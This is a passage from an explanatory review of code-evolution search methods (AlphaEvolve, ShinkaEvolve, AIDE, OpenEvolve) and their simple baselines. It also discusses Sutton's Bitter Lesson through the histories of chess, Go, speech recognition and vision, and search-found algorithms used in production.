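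Mathematicians had written the function as a sum of four fixed terms and looked for the best coefficients, which gave a product of 0.3523. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reduced it to 0.3521 using the same four terms. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rescaled them, because the unscaled terms involve such large numbers that computers make serious rounding errors. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482 for the same $20. The new formulation improved the result by 0.0039, about 20 times as much as any of the searches had with the old one.

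Every sum of four terms is also a sum of eight terms with four coefficients set to zero, so the larger search space must contain a sum at least as good as the best one in the smaller space. The rescaling made the larger space practical to search.

The effect also works in reverse. When Gideoni and colleagues banned circles with a radius above 0.1 in the packing problem, all three methods scored 2.514, well below the usual 2.636 or so. The ban excluded the best packings, which contain circles with a radius of about 0.13.

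They suggest that with enough money, all the methods would probably reach the same best result on any given formulation. This is convincing for the uncertainty inequality, where the search has only a few coefficients to choose, but less so for the sphere problem, where the methods' results were still far from each other and from the record when the money ran out.

### Hints in the prompt

ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing contains expert advice. It gives the best known score, suggests placing circles in corners and along edges, and names a software package for optimizing the radii. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that described just the task.

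Three runs each is a very small sample. Even if the hints made no difference, all the runs with hints would be among the four successes one time in five. But the baselines provide further evidence that hints matter. Gideoni and colleagues gave both baselines the same expert prompt, and both did worse than without it. Independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626, and sequential sampling from 2.6359 to 2.621.

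They suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints after seeing their own system's mistakes. Warning against a mistake helps a method that often makes it, but may distract one that rarely does. Independent sampling did benefit from a different hint, a function that calculates the largest possible radii for any given set of centres. With this function in the prompt, 1,000 samples were enough to find ShinkaEvolve's best packing.

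A paper that compares its own system, with a carefully developed prompt, to a rival's published score is therefore partly comparing prompts. This is like comparing a tuned optimizer with an untuned one, but it is harder to fix, because giving every method the same hints can still favour the method the hints were written for. Gideoni and colleagues used the bare prompt in their main comparison for this reason.

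### Agent designs that won by luck

Code evolution can also design AI agents. Each candidate is a program that answers a question by calling a language model several times and combining the results. Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve, another search system (ADAS), and independent sampling on questions from AIME, a mathematics competition. Each design could make up to ten calls per question to a small model, GPT-4.1 nano. The searches chose designs by their scores on the 30 questions from 2024, asked three times each, and the researchers then tested the chosen designs on the 2025 questions.

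Every design the searches chose lost more than 10 percentage points between the two tests. A plain majority vote takes the model's most common answer from five or ten attempts at the same question. Its score fell by only about 5 points, and it beat every design from the searches on the 2025 questions.

The 2025 questions were probably harder, which would account for the 5 points. Noise could account for much of the rest. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that it takes more than 60 repetitions of each question to reduce the standard deviation of a design's score to half a point. With three repetitions, the standard deviation would be about 2.2 points, and the highest score among 50 equally good designs would be about 5 points too high by luck.

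When the researchers tested the chosen designs ten times, the scores on the 2024 questions fell as well, and the designs from ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling became indistinguishable. In a random pair of tests, ShinkaEvolve's design had a 49% chance of scoring higher.

Improving the evaluation helped more than improving the search. Another run of independent sampling retested the top fifth of designs with more repetitions before choosing one, which required about half as much testing as evaluating every design thoroughly. Even with this more careful scoring, the chosen design did only about as well as a majority vote over ten answers, a method that takes a few lines of code.

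### Competitions and limited budgets

Gideoni and colleagues also compared sequential and independent sampling with AIDE, a code evolution system built for machine learning competitions. They used ten past competitions from the website Kaggle, in which entrants build models to predict things such as taxi fares. Each method had 24 hours and one graphics processor per competition. Sequential sampling beat AIDE on six of the ten, but independent sampling beat it on only two.

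Competition data have many quirks that the instructions don't mention, and programs written without feedback almost never ran. The researchers therefore added a step to both baselines in which the language model fixes its program until it works. The model needed feedback from running the code, but apparently didn't need AIDE's memory of past programs and their scores.

Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten difficult optimization problems from a benchmark called ALE-Bench. Each method could generate only 50 programs per problem, and such a small limit favours methods that work well from the start. ShinkaEvolve builds each program on earlier ones, often by editing part of an existing program instead of writing a new one. Gideoni and colleagues think this may waste attempts or commit the search to a poor approach early on.

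The main limitation of the comparison is its budget. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per mathematical problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 each time, so luck could have changed several of the nine results. Keeping a population of programs might also help only after thousands of rounds.

Gideoni and colleagues reply that their budgets were normal or generous for the field. ShinkaEvolve's developers had spent about $12 on their own circle-packing run. Gideoni and colleagues also cite a later study by Tsoukalas and colleagues, who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment searching for proofs of open mathematical statements. In that study, a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve. The pipeline still evolved code, so the study supports leaving out most of the components of code evolution, but not all of them.

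### Evidence for more elaborate search

A single run of a search method can be misleading. One of the best-known results from FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, is a large cap set, a set of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three in a line. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) reports that only four of 140 independent runs found it. At that rate, one run has a 3% chance of success, ten runs have a 25% chance, and it takes about 100 runs to reach 95%.

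FunSearch succeeded by repeating the whole evolutionary search many times and keeping the best result, which weakens claims that it is efficient. This also weakens tests that favour the baselines but use little compute, because a comparison with one run per problem would almost certainly have missed what FunSearch could do. Peran and colleagues recommend that researchers report the full distribution of results instead of the best one.

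Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *CODEEVOLVE*, argue for sophisticated search machinery. Their system keeps several populations of programs, lets the language model rewrite its own prompts, and shows the model a variety of good programs as inspiration. It beat both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine mathematical problems, with the same language models and budgets. When they removed parts of the system, they found that no single part explained its success and that the parts worked best together. Some evolutionary systems are evidently better than others, but the comparison included only evolutionary systems, so it doesn't establish that CODEEVOLVE would beat sequential sampling.

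### Quantum codes and the choice of measure

*Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues, 2026), a study at IBM, compared a language model with simpler searches for codes that protect quantum computers from errors. Which did better depended on the measure. Such a code spreads the information of k ideal qubits over n physical ones. Its distance d is the smallest number of physical qubits on which errors can change that information undetected. A code with a distance of 2 can detect a single error but can't correct it.

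The researchers studied codes that are each defined by two short polynomials. At one typical size, there are about 900 billion possible pairs. They had language models evolve programs that generate promising pairs for any size, and compared this with searches that used no language model. The table shows the sum of the largest k found at each of eight sizes.

| Search | Candidate codes | Total k |
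|---|---|---|
| Random polynomials | 80,000 | 299 |
| Evolution of polynomials | 80,000 | 703 |
| Evolution of programs, random edits | 14,000 | 1,037 |
| Evolution of programs, language model | 213,000 | 704 |

By this measure, random edits beat the language model easily. But every winning code they produced had a distance of at most 2, so none of them could correct errors. A common measure of overall quality is k × d² ÷ n, where k is the number of ideal qubits, d is the distance and n is the number of physical qubits. A code with 144 physical qubits, 72 ideal ones and a distance of 2 scores 72 × 4 ÷ 144 = 2. The best-known code of that size, with 12 ideal qubits and a distance of 12, scores 12 × 144 ÷ 144 = 12. The language model's search found codes scoring up to 8. It also found one scoring 12, but this turned out to be two copies of the best-known code side by side. Neither evolutionary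 search without a language model got above 4.

Evolution also did much better when candidates were written as programs rather than as polynomials, even with less than a fifth as many candidates. A small edit to a program can change a pattern that applies to all eight sizes, while a change to one polynomial affects only one code. The starting program also contained about 300 lines of human knowledge about good codes.

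Cruz-Benito and colleagues warn against concluding that the language model understood codes better. The budgets were very unequal, and the search with random edits used no information about distance, so nothing steered it away from useless codes. The language model did receive distance estimates, but many were wrong because the quick method that produced them overestimated distance by up to 12 times. In one family of codes with a distance of exactly 2, the quick method missed this low distance even after well over 100,000 attempts, while an exact method found it in less than a second. The researchers added the exact method to their later searches.

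### Does the scientific method help a language model?

Some systems are meant to make a language model reason like a scientist instead of just varying programs. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) built a system that had to state a hypothesis, predict a score, write the code, run the test and explain any difference from the prediction. When progress stalled, a second agent suggested a radically different view of the problem.

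The system wrote a program to find short DNA patterns where particular proteins bind. The program outperformed STREME, a standard tool, with an average score of 0.842 against 0.803, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It also ran 11 times faster.

Smith publicly registered a plan to test this explanation, then ran the test. Smith ran ten versions of the system, most with some part removed, ten times each, with at least 15 attempts per run. The baseline was the best of 15 programs generated independently by the same model. Seven of the ten versions failed to beat it. The table shows results for the baseline, the full system, and the version with the least guidance, which was given only the task and its last attempt.

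| Method | Average best score after 15 attempts | Best program on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Full scientific method | 0.794 | 0.877 |
| Minimal loop | 0.890 | 0.874 |
| Independent programs | 0.846 | 0.876 |

The full system did worse than independent sampling and used seven to eight times as much text. In the five versions that made predictions, the actual score fell within the predicted range only 32% to 61% of the time, and that rate did not improve with experience.

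The minimal loop clearly won on the test that guided the search, but that test used artificial data, and the advantage vanished on real DNA. In one run of another version, the score on real DNA rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699 as the program improved on the artificial test. Choosing programs by their artificial score could cause the same problem without any loop. In one collection of independent programs, the one with the best artificial score was among those that failed on real data.

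The near-tie on new data is weaker evidence than it looks, because Smith picked the best program of each kind by its score on that data, and those scores wouldn't be available in a real search. The best independent program was also the best of nearly 200, so the typical one was worse. The study covers one task, one language model (GLM-4.7) and ten runs per version. It is good evidence that this form of scientific reasoning didn't help this model. Smith argues more broadly that such agents only extract and recombine what they learned in training, but a single task can't establish that.

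### How much knowledge a random sample contains

Blind sampling does badly on most of these problems. In the search for quantum codes, testing ten times as many random polynomials raised the total only from 172 to 299. Random programs also failed in the search for optimizers. A language model, by contrast, needed at most 2,000 independent programs to come within 0.2% of the best known circle packing.

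The model's training data ended in January 2025, months before the AlphaEvolve results appeared, so it had not simply memorised the answers. But that data very likely covered standard methods of numerical optimization, and Gideoni and colleagues let each program run for up to five minutes. Many of the circle-packing programs were therefore probably small searches themselves, using methods that people designed.

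People contribute the rest when they set up the task. They chose eight terms for the uncertainty inequality, removed the humanoid's reward for standing still, and calculated a quantum code's distance exactly. Smith's first search went 49 consecutive runs without improving. It recovered after Smith replaced artificial data with real DNA and fixed a fault that had been deleting the detailed results before the model could read them.

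People set the search space, the background knowledge in the prompt and the evaluator, and current code evolution systems generally don't change them. Gideoni and colleagues expect most further gains to come from changing these parts. Until systems can do that well on their own, someone who understands the problem may gain more by spending an afternoon reformulating it than by using a more elaborate search.

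## The historical record in chess, Go, speech and vision

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that computing power has mattered more than human insight into particular problems over decades of AI research. He writes that general methods that use more computation have ultimately been the most effective, "and by a large margin".

Sutton argues that when researchers build their own knowledge of a task into a program, it helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then levels off, and the built-in knowledge can get in the way. The breakthrough comes from people who scale up search and learning instead. He attributes this to computation getting steadily cheaper while researchers plan as if the amount they have were fixed. If the price of computation halves every two years, the same budget buys about 1,000 times as much after 20 years.

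Sutton's essay takes its evidence from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. It mostly uses "search" to mean looking ahead through possible moves in a game, not generating and testing whole algorithms, so it offers little evidence on whether search or design finds better algorithms.

### Deep Blue's speed and its chess knowledge

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Sutton attributes the win to "massive, deep search" and recalls that the result dismayed the many researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of chess.

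A chess program looks ahead through moves and replies, then estimates who is winning in the positions it reaches. Deep Blue used alpha-beta search, which skips moves that can't affect the decision. Suppose the program has found a move that guarantees an equal position. If one reply to a second move would leave it a pawn down, it can reject the second move without examining the other replies.

Deep Blue had 480 special-purpose chips. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) reports that each one searched 2 to 2.5 million positions per second, or about a billion for the whole machine. Splitting one search among so many chips wastes much of their capacity, and the machine averaged about 126 million positions per second during the match. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) puts Kasparov's speed at two positions per second.

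But the machine also contained a great deal of chess knowledge. In slides for Hot Chips, a chip design conference, its designers listed among their aims putting every evaluation term from chess books on the chip and adding terms for every known weakness of chess computers. They called chip speed "secondary", and Hsu used the same word. The final evaluation had about 8,000 features, and the team set most of the feature values by hand. Grandmasters prepared the openings.

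Deep Blue is evidence for combining fast search with hand-written knowledge. Because its opponent was a person, the match didn't compare two ways of writing a chess program. A few years later, a grandmaster went over the 1997 games with Fritz, an ordinary chess program running on a laptop, and found that Fritz played better than Deep Blue. Better software had evidently made up for much slower hardware. Schaeffer credits the successes of game programs to a better understanding of the problems and to algorithmic insights, as well as to hardware.

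### Go with and without human games

Go was much harder for programs than chess because it has more possible moves and nobody could write down a good way to evaluate a position. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from the games of strong human players and then by playing against itself. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016.

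AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee Sedol, while running on fewer chips. DeepMind also trained the same kind of network on human games alone. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught one was beating it within a day of training. Because the two networks had the same structure, this comparison is closer to a controlled test of Sutton's claim than most of the historical record.

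The same project showed how much the network's structure mattered. DeepMind compared several network designs on the same training data. One human-designed change, adding connections that skip over layers, raised the program's playing strength by about 600 Elo points. Another, using one network both to choose moves and to evaluate positions, added about 600 more. On the Elo rating scale, a lead of 100 points corresponds to scoring about 64% against an opponent, and a lead of 600 to about 97%.

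### AlphaZero's two matches against Stockfish

AlphaZero applied this approach to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), starting from only the rules. Its chess opponent was Stockfish, an open-source program that had won the 2016 computer championship. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), Stockfish at the time evaluated a position by taking features that people had chosen, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, multiplying each by a weight, and adding up the results.

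AlphaZero won its first match against Stockfish without losing a game, but critics objected to the conditions. ChessBase's *Strategy University Vol. 4* recalls complaints that the match had crippled Stockfish, partly by giving it too little memory to store positions it had already examined. DeepMind then held a longer match under better conditions and published the results in December 2018 in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues.

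| | First match | Second match |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's memory for positions | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's share of the points | 64% | 57% |
| Equivalent Elo lead | 100 | 52 |

The second match confirmed that AlphaZero was stronger, but its lead was only about half as large. The hardware was also hard to compare, because Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, while AlphaZero had 44 cores and four of Google's TPU chips, which Stockfish can't use. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs for about nine hours just to generate the chess games that AlphaZero trained on.

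Deep Blue relied on searching more positions than anyone else. AlphaZero later beat Stockfish while examining about 60,000 positions per second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish, because its learned evaluation picked out the promising moves. Massive search therefore doesn't explain both victories. Sutton's thesis still covers both, since he counts search and learning as general methods.

DeepMind's researchers still designed the tree search, the network and the training objective. For each position, training reduced this quantity:

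loss = (z − v)² − Σ π × log p + c × (sum of squared weights)

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss) and v is the network's prediction of it. If the network predicts 0.2 and the player wins, the first term is 0.64. The second term pushes the network's move probabilities p toward the probabilities π from the tree search, and the third keeps the weights small.

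One comparison within the project does support leaving knowledge out. A Go board looks the same after a rotation or reflection, and AlphaGo Zero used this symmetry to turn each training position into eight. AlphaZero didn't use it, yet scored 61% against AlphaGo Zero after the same number of training steps.

### How Stockfish combined the two approaches

Stockfish's developers kept improving the engine after it lost to AlphaZero. According to the project's blog, version 11, released in January 2020, still used a hand-written evaluation and was 150 Elo points stronger than the version that had lost.

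In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network that evaluates positions. The project's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that a typical move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update part of the calculation instead of repeating it all. This makes the network fast enough for ordinary processors. In a test of 60,000 fast games against the hand-written evaluation, the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a lead of about 93 Elo points.

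This comparison was much cleaner than AlphaZero's matches because both sides used the same alpha-beta search on the same kind of hardware. It is good evidence that a learned evaluation beats one that experts had refined for years. But the developers had trained the network on millions of positions scored by moderately deep searches that used the hand-written evaluation, so the network's knowledge came partly from the evaluation it was replacing.

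The advantage was smaller when the programs had more time to search. In the ratings published by the Computer Chess Index (2026), version 12, the first release with the network, gained 168 points over version 11 in the fastest games and 90 in the slowest. A deeper search can apparently make up for some of the weaknesses in an evaluation.

Stockfish's developers later used AlphaZero's approach more directly. They reported that the training data for version 14 included billions of positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. In 2024, the team announced that version 16.1 no longer contained a hand-written evaluation. The old evaluation had been about 250 Elo points weaker, according to project documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*.

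Human chess knowledge has since returned to Stockfish in a different form. Version 18, from January 2026, added inputs to the network that show which pieces are under threat. The Stockfish team reports that the release gained up to 46 points over version 17. For version 19, the team removed some threat inputs as redundant and added inputs describing pairs of pawns, and the release gained up to 44 more. Other changes contributed to both gains. People chose which relationships between pieces to include in the inputs, and training determined how much each one was worth. The program still uses alpha-beta search with many rules specific to chess, and it still wins the main computer championships.

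### Speech recognition before and after statistics

Sutton's third example is speech recognition, starting with a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored in the 1970s. Some teams used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton says they lost to methods that were more statistical and based on hidden Markov models.

A hidden Markov model treats speech as a series of hidden states, such as the beginning, middle and end of a vowel. Each state has probabilities for the sounds it produces and for the state that comes next, which a computer estimates from recordings. A recogniser then looks for the words W that maximise:

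P(sounds | W) × P(W)

The first factor measures how well the words fit the sounds, and the second measures how likely the words are regardless of the sounds. "Two" and "too" fit the same sounds equally well, so only the second factor distinguishes them.

The competition was less clear-cut than Sutton's summary suggests. The most successful system, Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy, used hand-written rules for grammar and pronunciation, which its builders combined into a single network of possible utterances. The program searched this network for the best match, keeping only the most promising paths. Harpy also borrowed from earlier work with Markov models, so it mixed the two approaches. Statistical systems took over in the following decade.

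Those systems also contained human knowledge. People usually supplied the list of speech sounds, a dictionary of pronunciations and a way of measuring frequencies that imitates the ear. Neural networks later took over more of this work. This history fits the direction of Sutton's argument, because each generation of systems learned more from data, but every generation still relied on some human choices.

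### The 2012 ImageNet result

In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses to place each photograph in one of 1,000 categories. AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, failed on 15.3% of the photographs, while the best rival failed on 26.2%.

AlexNet's rivals used hand-built image features such as SIFT, which summarises the directions of edges in a small patch. Sutton says that computer vision has since discarded such features. But the leading rivals also learned from the contest's 1.2 million labelled training images, using a learning algorithm to decide how to combine the features people had designed. The contest therefore compared learned features with hand-built ones, not learning with hand-written rules alone. AlexNet's winning entry also used extra training images, but its error without them was 16.4%, still far lower than its rivals'.

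AlexNet's main structural idea, convolution, also came from people. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter everywhere in an image, so a network that can detect an edge in one corner can detect it anywhere. A filter covering 3 × 3 pixels of a grey image has nine weights. Connecting every pixel of a 224 × 224 image to every cell of an output of the same size would take about 2.5 billion weights. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks build in convolution and certain invariances, but says these are the only notions they use.

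### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks sees convolution as a reason to reject Sutton's conclusion. In *A Better Lesson*, he argues that making a network learn that objects can appear anywhere in an image would take many times more computation. People also choose each network's structure and training procedure, and they collect and label the data. Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to say that such systems succeed without human knowledge, because the human work has only moved to these tasks.

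| Winner | What it learned from data | What people designed |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Very little | Search, most of the evaluation, chips, opening moves |
| Statistical speech recognition | Probabilities of sounds and words | Types of state, pronunciations, sound measurements |
| AlexNet | Image features and how to combine them | Convolution, layers, training objective, labels |
| AlphaZero | Move probabilities and evaluation | Tree search, network, training objective |
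| Stockfish 19 | Evaluation | Search rules, network and its inputs |

Brooks is right that every winning system contains a lot of design, but this doesn't refute Sutton. Sutton objects mainly to building in what people know, such as the value of a bishop, and not to designing ways of learning. The two are hard to separate, though. Convolution builds in a fact about the visual world, and Stockfish's new inputs build in facts about chess, yet both help.

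A reader's comment below Brooks's essay suggests that good built-in knowledge rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. Convolution mostly does this, because a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left. In chess, giving the bishop a fixed value rules out some right solutions, because a bishop's value depends on the position.

Brooks also objected that progress in chips was slowing and that learning used too much power. He noted that self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts for computation, while a brain needs 20. This objection has held up badly as a forecast that scaling would soon become impractical. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation used to train notable models has grown about fourfold each year. Chips alone have not improved nearly that fast, so much of the growth must have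 come from higher spending. Brooks's advice to count all the resources a solution uses, including data and human effort, still applies.

### Which side do language models support?

The success of large language models seems to support Sutton's argument, since they are general learners that improve with more computation. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that scaling has kept working but asks where its limits are and which problems Sutton's lesson applies to.

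Sutton is more critical of language models than this suggests. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they mimic people instead of figuring out what to do. *Richard Sutton father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, a summary of the interview, quotes him as conceding that starting with human knowledge and then adding scalable methods need not be bad in principle. His objection is that it has worked out badly in practice.

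In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Patel replied that imitation learning complements reinforcement learning. Go offers some support to both sides. AlphaGo began with human games and beat Lee Sedol, while AlphaGo Zero did better without them. But a computer can easily play millions of games of Go and score each one exactly. Where experience is hard to gather or score, human data may be a much better place to start.

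Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton left his previous company in July 2026 to found Oak Lab, which aims to build AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. In an interview that month with 金 (2026), *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, Sutton said he was disappointed that the field had spent eight years focusing on human data after AlphaZero showed what learning from simulated experience could do. He considers language models roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. But his alternative, a design called OaK, is not ready to build. Sutton estimates that general AI may take another 5, 10 or even 20 years, according to 胡 (2026) in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*.

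Many people see language models as the greatest success of Sutton's "bitter lesson", while Sutton sees them as a departure from it. If the same result can count as evidence for or against the lesson, the lesson is too loosely defined to test well.

### Why the four histories are weak evidence

Sutton chose the four fields after their outcomes were known. A fair test would list many problems in advance, specify which methods count as general, and then count how often those methods won. His essay also sets no deadline for general methods to win. If a knowledge-based method is still ahead after ten years, a defender of the lesson can always reply that not enough time has passed.

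The winners also usually had more computation, more data and newer ideas than the methods they beat. Nobody knows how well 1970s speech systems would have done if equally large teams had kept improving them with modern computers. Chess provides some evidence, since the hand-written version of Stockfish gained 150 rating points after AlphaZero's victory but then lost to a learned evaluation on equal hardware.

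The encyclopedia entry *Bitter lesson* describes more systematic evidence. A review of 20 years of papers from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, found "a strong adherence" to the lesson's principles. In experiments on actor-critic methods, general techniques for stabilising training did significantly better than improvements specific to reinforcement learning. The experiments are stronger evidence than the review, because conference papers reflect fashion as well as what works. But people designed both kinds of technique, so the experiments support general designs over specialised ones without showing that search beats design.

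### How much came from computing and how much from algorithms

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) analyses more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and estimates that better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance every eight to nine months. Even so, it attributes 60–95% of the improvement in performance to more computation and only 5–40% to better algorithms.

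Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the algorithmic gains to specific inventions. They removed or replaced parts of small language models, measured how much more computation the models then needed, and extrapolated to 2023 computing budgets. This accounted for an efficiency gain of about 3,360 times, compared with the gain of about 22,000 times that the earlier analysis implied for the period.

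| Change | Estimated gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6 times | 12% |

The gains multiply, so their shares are calculated with logarithms. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time. The transformer, which people designed in 2017, can process a whole passage in parallel during training.

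The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. At one level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer, and at a better level it needed 29 times as much. Most other changes gave less than a twofold gain, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains of the changes tested gives 21.7 times, but the measured combined gain was 7.9 times.

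These results make any division of credit between computing and algorithms somewhat arbitrary. The transformer would have helped much less without the growth in computing, and much of the extra computing would have been wasted on LSTMs. This supports Sutton's claim that the most important methods are the ones that keep improving with scale. The results also support Brooks, because the transformer, a single human design, accounts for most of the measured algorithmic progress.

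These figures are uncertain. The largest model tested had 29 million weights, so the figure of 352 depends on the trend continuing far beyond that size. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, and better tuning of them could lower the figure. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data, which may explain part of the remaining gap between 3,360 and 22,000.

They warn that an algorithm could even do worse than its rivals on small tasks but better on large ones. A researcher who could run only small experiments would reject such an algorithm, as the search for Lion would have.

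## Results in production, and guarantees that do not predict speed

Most of the comparisons so far used benchmarks that researchers chose. A few algorithms found by search have gone into software that people use every day, where even a 1% gain can be worth a lot of money. In nearly every case, the people who ran the search also measured the gain.

### AlphaDev's routines in the C++ library

AlphaDev's short sorting routines replaced code in the libc++ library that had not changed in more than ten years. Mankowitz and colleagues measured the speed gains themselves, on ARM, Intel and AMD processors.

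The gain of up to 70% on lists of five shrank to about 1.7% on very long lists because the short routines do only a small part of the work there. If those routines took 70% less time and the whole sort took 1.7% less, they accounted for about 2.4% of the original time (0.017 ÷ 0.7), which is the most that speeding them up could save. The change was still worth making because computers run these routines so often.

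AlphaDev also found a program for decoding numbers in Protocol Buffers, Google's format for storing and sending structured data. On inputs containing a single number, it was about three times as fast as the human benchmark. But the search checked correctness on only 80 inputs, chosen to cover common uses. These tests can't prove the decoder correct, although a finite set of tests can do so for a sorting program.

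### AlphaEvolve's savings at Google

Novikov and colleagues report that Google has used AlphaEvolve's results in its data centres, in training its Gemini models and in chip design.

In the data centres, the problem was how to assign jobs to machines. A machine with free memory but no free processor time can't accept another job, so that memory is wasted. AlphaEvolve found a short formula that ranks machines for each job. Engineers tested it on a simulator of past workloads, then measured it in operation, where it recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

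AlphaEvolve improved the rule used in training Gemini to split large matrix multiplications into blocks that fit a chip's memory. With the new rule, this operation ran 23% faster on average than with the experts' rule, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. A 23% increase in speed reduces the operation's time by about 19%, so the operation must have taken only about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also sped up another operation, attention, by 32% in one configuration.

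The chip result was more modest. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google's chip designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. However, the software that turns such designs into hardware had found the same saving independently.

The data-centre figure is strong evidence in one respect, because it comes from live operation and not just a simulator. But only Google can check it, and companies have little reason to publish deployments that failed.

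### Gains in open-source tools

Outsiders can more easily check improvements to open-source software. *Agentic Algorithm Engineering (AAE)*, from Heidelberg University's Algorithm Engineering Group, presents instructions that make coding agents state a testable hypothesis before each experiment and check correctness after each change. The group reports an 8.9-fold speedup, with no change in answers, for VieCut, a program that finds the lowest-weight set of connections whose removal splits a network in two. It also reports making a graph-partitioning program 3.9 times as fast and a maximum-flow program 3.0 times as fast, with the latter's answers verified on 164 problems.

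The first two improvements are in released versions of the software. They came from a mixture of search and design, because the agents need a hypothesis to try a change but keep the change only if the measurements support it. The results don't show whether the hypotheses helped. Testing that would require a comparison with agents that skip them, like the one Smith ran on DNA patterns.

### Berkeley's tests against published designs

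In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used code evolution on 11 problems in computer systems, such as scheduling jobs and moving data between clouds. They mostly used OpenEvolve, an open-source system based on AlphaEvolve's main ideas. Where possible, they compared the results with published human designs. Each search took 40 minutes to 12 hours and cost at most $20, not counting the hours or days people spent setting it up.

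One of the problems is how to run a long job cheaply before a deadline. Cloud companies sell spare machines, called spot instances, for 60–90% less than the normal price, but can take them back at any time. Each switch to a new machine uses up time on setup. The best published policy, Uniform Progress, won an award at a leading conference in 2024. It spreads the work evenly over the available time, and when the job falls behind, it uses any spot instance it can get. This can put the job further behind when spot instances keep disappearing, because the job then spends much of its time on setup.

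The evolved policy tracks how stable spot instances have been recently. If they look unreliable and there is time to spare, it waits. If the deadline is close, it pays for a normal machine. The policy saved 7% more than Uniform Progress on average, and up to 16.7% more in individual cases. The idea is easy to understand afterwards, and an engineer could have thought of it. But Cheng and colleagues used 30% of the test cases to guide the search and reported results on all of them, so overfitting may account for some of the gain.

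Most of the 11 results come from simulators, which can be very simple. The simulator for scheduling database transactions assumes every operation takes the same time. Gains measured in simulators are weaker evidence of practical value than Google's 0.7%, even when they are much larger.

### Three runs instead of one

In a follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In*, the Berkeley group tested three code-evolution systems on ten problems, running each three times per problem. One of them, GEPA, has a language model explain in words what went wrong before it rewrites a program. The table shows average scores with GPT-5 as the language model.

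| Task | Better score | Human design | OpenEvolve | GEPA | ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing faulty network readings | Higher | 0.822 | 0.930 | 0.916 | 0.923 |
| Placing AI models on GPUs | Higher | 21.9 | 26.2 | 26.2 | 26.3 |
| Reordering database tables | Higher | 0.692 | 0.710 | 0.713 | 0.712 |
| Scheduling transactions | Higher | 2,725 | 4,239 | 3,752 | 4,090 |
| Spot instances, several regions | Lower | 92.3 | 81.5 | 79.5 | 79.8 |
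| Controlling network congestion | Higher | 69.0 | 92.2 | 69.0 | 89.5 |
| Balancing work between GPUs | Higher | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.118 |
| Spot instances, one region | Lower | 101.7 | 112.7 | 99.1 | 107.2 |
| Copying data between clouds | Lower | 626 | 927 | 690 | 955 |
| Organising a team of AI agents | Higher | 0.380 | 0.333 | 0.290 | 0.271 |

All three systems beat the human design on five tasks, and none did on the last two. On spot instances in one region, OpenEvolve's average result was worse than that of the human policy it had beaten in the first study. This may be because each run had only 100 rounds, while the original search had 400 and found its best policy in round 389. Either way, someone who runs OpenEvolve once for a similar number of rounds should not expect to beat the published policy.

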